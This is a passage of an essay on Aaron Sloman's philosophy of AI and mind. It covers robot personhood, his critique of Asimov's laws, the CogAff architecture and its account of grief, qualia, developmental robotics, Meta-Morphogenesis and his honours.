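Sloman was much more cautious about intelligent robots. In the preface, he expected people to make them, with philosophers' help, in "a few hundred or a few thousand years". Some people would then accept robots as friends, while others would use "all the old racialist arguments" to deny that they were persons. He thought that whether to treat a robot like a person, or at least like a cat or a chimpanzee, was ultimately an ethical question, not a factual one.

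The comparison with racism assumes too much. Racists deny people's standing because of colour, which has no bearing on whether someone can suffer. A sceptic doubts that a robot can suffer, and may have reasons unrelated to prejudice. The question also cannot be purely ethical if the answer depends on whether the robot feels anything. Sloman's view is easier to defend if he means only that being made of metal should not decide the question.

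The Computer Revolution in Philosophy has an epilogue on cruelty to robots, and in 2002 Sloman wrote a piece describing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as unethical. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey human orders unless they would cause such harm, and may protect itself only when this does not conflict with the other two laws. A robot would therefore have to destroy itself if someone told it to. The laws are safety rules that wrong nobody if the robot is only a machine, but they amount to slavery if it is a person, in which case Sloman's objection follows naturally from what he wrote in 1978.

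Sloman also added a note to the epilogue on the "singularity", the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer keep up. He revised the note in July 2017. In chapter 6 he had already given a reason to doubt talk of superintelligence. A large mind has to find the right item in an enormous store, and no index can anticipate every use, so it would have "typically human failings", he says, however fast the computer. This is a good argument against an infallible machine, but a superintelligence only has to make far fewer mistakes than we do.

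### The later notes and AI in 2026

Some of Sloman's technical judgements have aged badly. In 1978 he saw no reason to think that very large numbers of processors working in parallel would help, because they might make an uncontrollable mess of a shared memory. But the neural networks behind current AI run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. He also thought that general mechanisms mattered much less to intelligence than knowledge of particular subjects. Current models contain a huge amount of such knowledge, but they acquire it through general learning methods.

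In notes updated in 2019, before large language models came into wide use, Sloman wrote that the successes of deep learning were "all narrowly bounded by the data used". He thought people, and possibly some other animals, could go further because they extrapolate from theories about how things work.

In 1978 Sloman held that all modern digital computers are equivalent in principle, and that more storage and new programs can overcome any limit except speed. He also expected the old debate about synthetic a priori knowledge to "dissolve" once people saw how many ways a computer could make inferences. But in June 2019 he suspected that a purely digital computer might be unable to reason about space as the ancient geometers did. He suggested that the necessary mechanism might lie in the chemistry of the brain. In the abstract of the 2019 edition of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, he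 noted that the geometers' discoveries remained unexplained after forty years.

AI has since made mathematical discoveries of its own. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model suggested extra points to add to the figure, and a second program deduced what followed. Kant's geometer also adds to the figure when he draws the extra line through the corner of the triangle. Olympiad problems have known answers, but AI systems have since solved major open problems too.

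It is no longer plausible, at least in mathematics, that their data narrowly limits what such systems can do, since nobody had proofs of those open problems for them to copy. Sloman can still say that they learned from a vast record of human mathematics, whereas the first geometers had no textbooks. A machine that proves theorems by another route does not explain how those geometers came to see that something *must* be so. But this defence weakens his position, because if digital computers can reach the same theorems and much harder ones, any special chemistry in the brain explains at most how humans do mathematics and does not limit what computers can discover.

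Sloman points out that children of five or six often understand that if spoons match forks one to one, and forks match plates, then the spoons must match the plates, and there is no need to lay them out and check. He finds it wildly implausible that children deduce this from axioms. In 1978 he thought nobody could hope to design a complete adult robot. At best, people might build a "baby mind" that absorbed a culture through years of interaction with others.

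He was half right. Language models absorb a culture, but mostly from written text and without a childhood. They show that a machine can acquire many adult abilities this way, but not how a child who cannot yet read learns that the spoons must match the plates. A better test would be a machine that started with roughly what an infant has and learned from similar experience. On his PhilPeople page, Sloman warns against starting such a machine with no innate knowledge, because evolution does not produce animals that way.

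Sloman has long been impressed by animals' spatial abilities, and asked in 1978 how a bee lands on a flower without crashing into it. Machines have made progress in this area, though less than in mathematics. In 2022 Google researchers presented SayCan, in which a language model suggested steps towards a goal, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill. A second component, trained on robots' earlier attempts, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at each step from where it was. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, launched in March 2025, was built on a general-purpose model and controlled the robot's movements directly. In demonstrations, robots running it folded origami and packed a snack into a bag.

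What a model learns from text and images can therefore help it control a body, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from data gives only narrow skills. But SayCan's estimates could show only that a step was unlikely to work. Even perfect success at such tasks would not show whether a robot could recognize that a movement was impossible without trying it, as Sloman thinks some animals may be able to. Researchers could investigate this by giving animals and robots the same unfamiliar obstacle and recording which movements each never tries.

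## Birmingham since 1991: research, collaborators and honours

In 1991, after 27 years at Sussex, Sloman took up a research chair in the School of Computer Science at Birmingham, where he started the Cognition and Affect project. The psychologist Glyn Humphreys and several research students, including Luc Beaudoin and Ian Wright, joined him. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) set out the plan to design an agent that has many motives at once and has to decide which of them to think about. Its starting points included Sloman's 1978 sketch of a mind and a paper on emotions that he had written at Sussex.

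### Why robots will have emotions

In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), Sloman and Croucher argued that to understand emotions we have to understand motives and how they disturb one another. They built on an idea that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, published in 1967. Simon asked how a system that does one thing at a time could serve many needs. It can usually take them in turn, dropping each goal once it has achieved it or spent too long on it. But some needs, such as escaping a predator, are urgent, so the system also needs a process that runs alongside the main one, detects emergencies and can interrupt it.

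Sloman and Croucher predicted that intelligent machines would probably have emotions too, if they had several motives and limited abilities and lived in a changing world they could not fully predict. Nobody would have to build the emotions in. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) recalls Sloman and Croucher's comparison with "thrashing" in computers. A computer running too many programs for its memory can spend nearly all its time moving data in and out, and get little work done. Thrashing is a side effect of overloading useful mechanisms, not something engineers design.

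In Sloman and Croucher's view, the machinery that produces emotions is useful, but a particular emotion may be only an unwanted side effect of it. Many other theorists hold that each emotion exists because it does something for us.

### Three layers and a filter

The Birmingham group divided the architecture of a mind into three layers. The reactive layer responds directly to what happens, by innate or learned reflexes, and can do many things at once. In Sloman's view, insects have little beyond this layer. The deliberative layer represents things that are not happening now, such as possible actions, and compares them. A chimpanzee can do this to some extent. The third layer, meta-management, monitors and redirects deliberation. Someone who notices that they keep weighing the same options, and puts the decision off until tomorrow, is using meta-management.

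Deliberation can handle only a few things at a time, so it needs protection from interruptions. In H-CogAff, the group's design for a human mind, reactive mechanisms constantly produce new motives. Quick, rough rules give each motive a degree of "insistence", and only motives insistent enough to pass a filter reach deliberation. As Beaudoin and colleagues explain, a hungry agent that spots food would normally start thinking about how to get it. If something is attacking the agent, the filter becomes stricter, and the agent may not even notice that it wants to eat.

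The filter's rules have to be rough, because careful weighing would use up the deliberation that the filter is there to protect. Rough rules lead to mistakes. For example, a tune stuck in someone's head can keep interrupting their thoughts even though it is neither important nor urgent.

Sloman later classified emotions by the layer they disturb. Being startled disturbs the reactive layer, while apprehension or relief disturbs the deliberative layer. He calls the state in which meta-management loses control of attention a tertiary emotion. Beaudoin had already called this state "perturbance" because he was tired of arguments about what "emotion" ought to mean.

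### Grief

Grief is the group's main example of perturbance. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, used a case study to explain why thoughts of a dead person keep seizing a mourner's attention.

Their explanation begins with attachment. Over the years, someone close to another person acquires expectations, plans, habits and sources of new motives about that person, and these spread throughout the architecture. Suppose that for twenty years a woman rang her brother whenever their football team won. A week after his death, she is writing a report when she hears on the radio that the team has won, and this produces the motive to ring him. The quick rules still rate the motive as insistent, so it passes the filter and interrupts her before she remembers that he is dead.

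She decides to put off thinking about him until the evening, but that decision does not change the rules or remove the source of the motive, so the next reminder gets through in the same way. She cannot delete the attachment either, because it is not stored in any one place. She has to dismantle it piece by piece, which involves much thinking about him.

Sloman distinguishes this from the sorrow of a dog that has lost its master. On this theory, part of the difference must be that a dog has much less control over its attention to begin with, so it has less control to lose.

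Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, thought the paper gave important insights into emotions like grief, especially the intrusive thoughts. But they questioned its notions of perturbance and self-control, and objected that it reduced grief to a need to reorganise one's mind. They thought grief might also do other things for a person's feelings and motives. In another commentary with the same title, Lloyd describes trying to think about the paper while watching his one-year-old daughter open and close a cabinet door. A pang of love for her interrupted his thinking, an example of a perturbance that was neither long nor unhappy.

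The tune in the head is a bigger problem, because it fits the definition of perturbance about as well as grief does, yet nobody would call it an emotion. So losing control of attention cannot be what makes grief an emotion, or what makes it painful. It explains why grief is so intrusive, but the rest of grief needs another account. Wright and colleagues did not claim that people's minds actually contain this architecture.

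### What the group built

Wright and Sloman tested part of the theory in a series of programs called MINDER. A simulated nursemaid looks after several babies near a ditch. She has seven motives, such as feeding a baby, building a fence, or carrying a baby to a first-aid station after it has fallen into the ditch. A baby crawling towards the ditch matters more than a hungry one, but feeding the hungry one becomes more urgent the longer it waits. The nursemaid copes less well as the number of babies rises.

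Sloman and Riccardo Poli also produced SimAgent, a toolkit for building simulated agents like these. Researchers outside the group have used it, and Sloman suspects that more would have if it had not depended on Pop-11.

MINDER shows that competing motives can disrupt a system that nobody designed to be anxious, much as the 1981 paper suggested. It does not test the account of grief, because the nursemaid is not attached to anyone.

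Nobody has implemented the whole architecture as a program. Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright (1994), in *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes*, called their designs "broad and shallow", meaning they combined many abilities but worked out few of them in detail. Twenty years later Dean Petters, a former student of Sloman's, wrote in the volume by Wyatt and colleagues that H-CogAff had "not been implemented in its entirety", although he and Wright had built parts of it. The weakness of Sloman's 1978 sketch therefore remained. The explanation of grief depends on how all three layers interact, and nobody has run that interaction as a program.

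### Virtual machines and consciousness

In 2003 Sloman and the philosopher Ron Chrisley published a paper that tried to explain how a machine could have *qualia*, philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of blue or the feel of an itch. The paper is relevant to the possible objection that even a complete program would leave out how grief feels.

A virtual machine is a machine that exists because a program is running. A computer playing chess may detect a threat to its queen and move the queen as a result. An engineer with a microscope would find no threats or queens in the circuits, but the threat still helps to explain the move. Sloman and Chrisley regard a mind as a very complicated virtual machine that runs on a brain. Their central claim, as later stated in *Architectural Requirements for Consciousness* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016), is that qualia are properties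 of parts of the states of such a machine.

To recognise a cup, a visual system must first produce intermediate descriptions of colours, edges and surfaces. Suppose a robot's meta-management can inspect these descriptions and develops its own categories for sorting them. These private categories for how things look to the robot would depend on its history and internal states, so it could not compare them directly with anyone else's. It might well wonder whether other robots saw blue as it did. Sloman and Chrisley hoped that understanding the robot's puzzlement would reduce our own. In Boden's reading of the theory, a house-fly may have qualia too, but cannot notice them.

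Daniel Dennett's arguments suggest an objection to Sloman and Chrisley's account of qualia. Qualia are supposed to be private, impossible to describe, immediately known, and what they are regardless of their relations to anything else. Dennett argues that nothing has all these properties, so there are no qualia. If he is right, Sloman and Chrisley must be describing something else. In a second paper of the same year, mainly Chrisley's work, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) point out that people rarely defend the last step of arguments like this, from the claim that nothing has the supposed properties to the conclusion that the thing doesn't exist. The step needs a defence because people can be wrong about what something is like even though it exists, as they were when they thought that whales were fish.

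This is a good answer to Dennett, but it does not answer the critic who thinks feeling has been left out. The story about the robot explains why the robot would be puzzled, whether or not it feels anything. Even if the same story explains our own puzzlement, it does not explain why we feel anything.

### Jackie Chappell and the CoSy robots

In work published in 2005 and 2007, Sloman and the biologist Jackie Chappell examined where a mind's abilities come from. Biologists call a species *precocial* if its young can largely look after themselves from the start, like ducklings, and *altricial* if they are helpless, like the young of crows and humans. Oddly, some of the most intelligent animals are altricial.

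Chappell and Sloman suggested that in altricial species genes do not lead to adult behaviour by a single route. Some abilities develop late and build on what the animal has already learned from its surroundings. For example, human genes can produce a child who learns to control her fingers and can later apply this skill to inventions such as keyboards, which did not exist when those genes evolved. Chappell's chapter for Wyatt and colleagues describes orangutans that cross wide gaps between trees by using their weight to bend the branches the right way. A fixed routine would not work well because the branches and gaps vary so much.

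The title of the 2005 paper refers to a "spectrum for robots", and engineers face a similar choice. A robot built for one production line can start out competent, but one that has to cope with any household would do better starting with a few abilities and good ways of acquiring more.

Sloman later applied the idea to autism. If abilities build on one another, a fault at one stage can impede several later ones, and he suggested that autistic people's difficulty in understanding other minds might be an example. He also hoped to explain why Nadia, an autistic child with a remarkable gift for drawing, lost some of it as she learned to speak. This work was still in progress in 2014, and a single child's case is very limited evidence.

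The European Union funded the CoSy robot project for four years from 2004. Sloman proposed that its robots should practise on "polyflaps", shapes cut from a flat sheet and folded once. They have no everyday use, so a robot has to find out how each one behaves when pushed or turned over.

Jeremy Wyatt, a Birmingham colleague who worked on CoSy's successor, CogX, discusses this kind of prediction in the 2014 volume, using Sloman's contrast between Humean and Kantian predictors. A Humean predictor, named after David Hume, has learned from many pushes what usually happens next, while a Kantian one works out what must happen from the structure of the situation, for example from the fact that two rigid objects cannot pass through each other. The question from Sloman's thesis had become one about how to program a robot arm. Boden judged, however, that the demonstrations from both projects reflected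 "only a small subset" of Sloman's theoretical ideas.

### Meta-Morphogenesis

Alan Turing published a paper in 1952 on morphogenesis, the process by which an embryo acquires its form. He showed mathematically how chemicals that react and spread could produce a pattern in almost uniform tissue. In one version, a chemical promotes the production of both itself and a second chemical, which suppresses the first and spreads faster. Wherever the first chemical happens to be slightly more concentrated, it builds up, while the second spreads outwards and stops the first from building up nearby. This produces separate spots.

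Sloman has presented his Meta-Morphogenesis project, begun in 2011, as a guess at what Turing might have studied if he had not died in 1954. He described it in one of his four contributions to a 2013 book on Turing's work. The project extends Turing's question about how chemistry produces new shapes, asking how evolution produces new ways of processing information and how these in turn change what evolution can produce. For example, an animal that can remember where it hid its food can survive in places with long winters, where natural selection then favours still better memories.

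He wants this history to lead eventually to Euclid. His conjecture, which Boden quotes, begins with the ability to see what one's surroundings make possible or prevent, which the psychologist James Gibson studied. An ape may see that it cannot get through a particular gap. Sloman thinks the ancient geometers' predecessors had more general versions of this ability, and could reason about what was impossible for any shape of a certain kind.

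So far the project has produced papers, talks and many questions, but no working model of how anyone discovered geometry. In 2019 Sloman still regarded those discoveries as unexplained. The project is perhaps best judged as a very ambitious research agenda.

One of its questions is whether chemical mechanisms, which combine gradual and sudden changes, can produce results that ordinary computation cannot, or cannot produce quickly. The second possibility is much more plausible. A digital computer can approximate a gradual change as finely as we like, so the continuity of chemistry does not show that it can do something a computer cannot. But the approximation may be extremely slow, and an animal needs the result in time to act.

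### Reputation

The volume edited by Wyatt and colleagues grew out of a symposium at Birmingham in September 2011 for Sloman's 75th birthday. About seventy people came. The novelist David Lodge took part in a reading from a play based on his novel *Thinks...* and spoke about how Sloman had helped him with its science and philosophy.

Most of the contributors were former students or colleagues, so the book is unlikely to contain hostile criticism. It does contain some evidence of Sloman's influence. Jeremy Baxter, who worked on planning systems for robots, says the Birmingham architecture inspired some of his designs. He found meta-management useful for stopping a robot from repeating the same plan or planning for too long.

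In her history of cognitive science, Boden listed a couple of dozen promising lines of research and said that if she had to choose one, it would be Sloman's work on the architecture of the mind. She had known him since 1962 and called him a very dear friend, which may have influenced her choice. She said recognition came late because few people in AI were studying whole minds, younger American researchers tended to dismiss anything that did not run as a program, and most philosophers knew too little about AI to engage with him.

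By the early 2000s emotion had become fashionable in AI. In 2002 someone from a US government-funded research centre rang Sloman to ask about modelling the emotions of terrorists. He replied that this was beyond the state of the art, and by his own account he was the first person they had contacted who said so. British computer scientists later voted to make "The Architecture of Brain and Mind" one of seven Grand Challenges for their field, and Sloman served on the five-member committee that was to pursue it.

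### Retirement and honours

Accounts disagree about when Sloman gave up his chair. The University of Birmingham's *Professor receives prestigious award for research* reports that he formally retired in 2001, while his university profile gives 2002. Conscious Robots' *Aaron Sloman* lists him as professor until 2005 and honorary professor afterwards. He may have retired first and received the honorary title later, but that is a guess. His title is Honorary Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science, not emeritus professor, and his university profile describes him as still doing research full time.

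Sloman is a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, of its British counterpart, the AISB, and of the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence. Sussex gave him an honorary doctorate of science in July 2006, and he became a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute in 2018. In 2020 the American Philosophical Association awarded him its Barwise Prize for his contributions to philosophy and computing. When the University of Birmingham announced the prize, it said he was still trying to explain what is true in Kant's account of mathematical knowledge.
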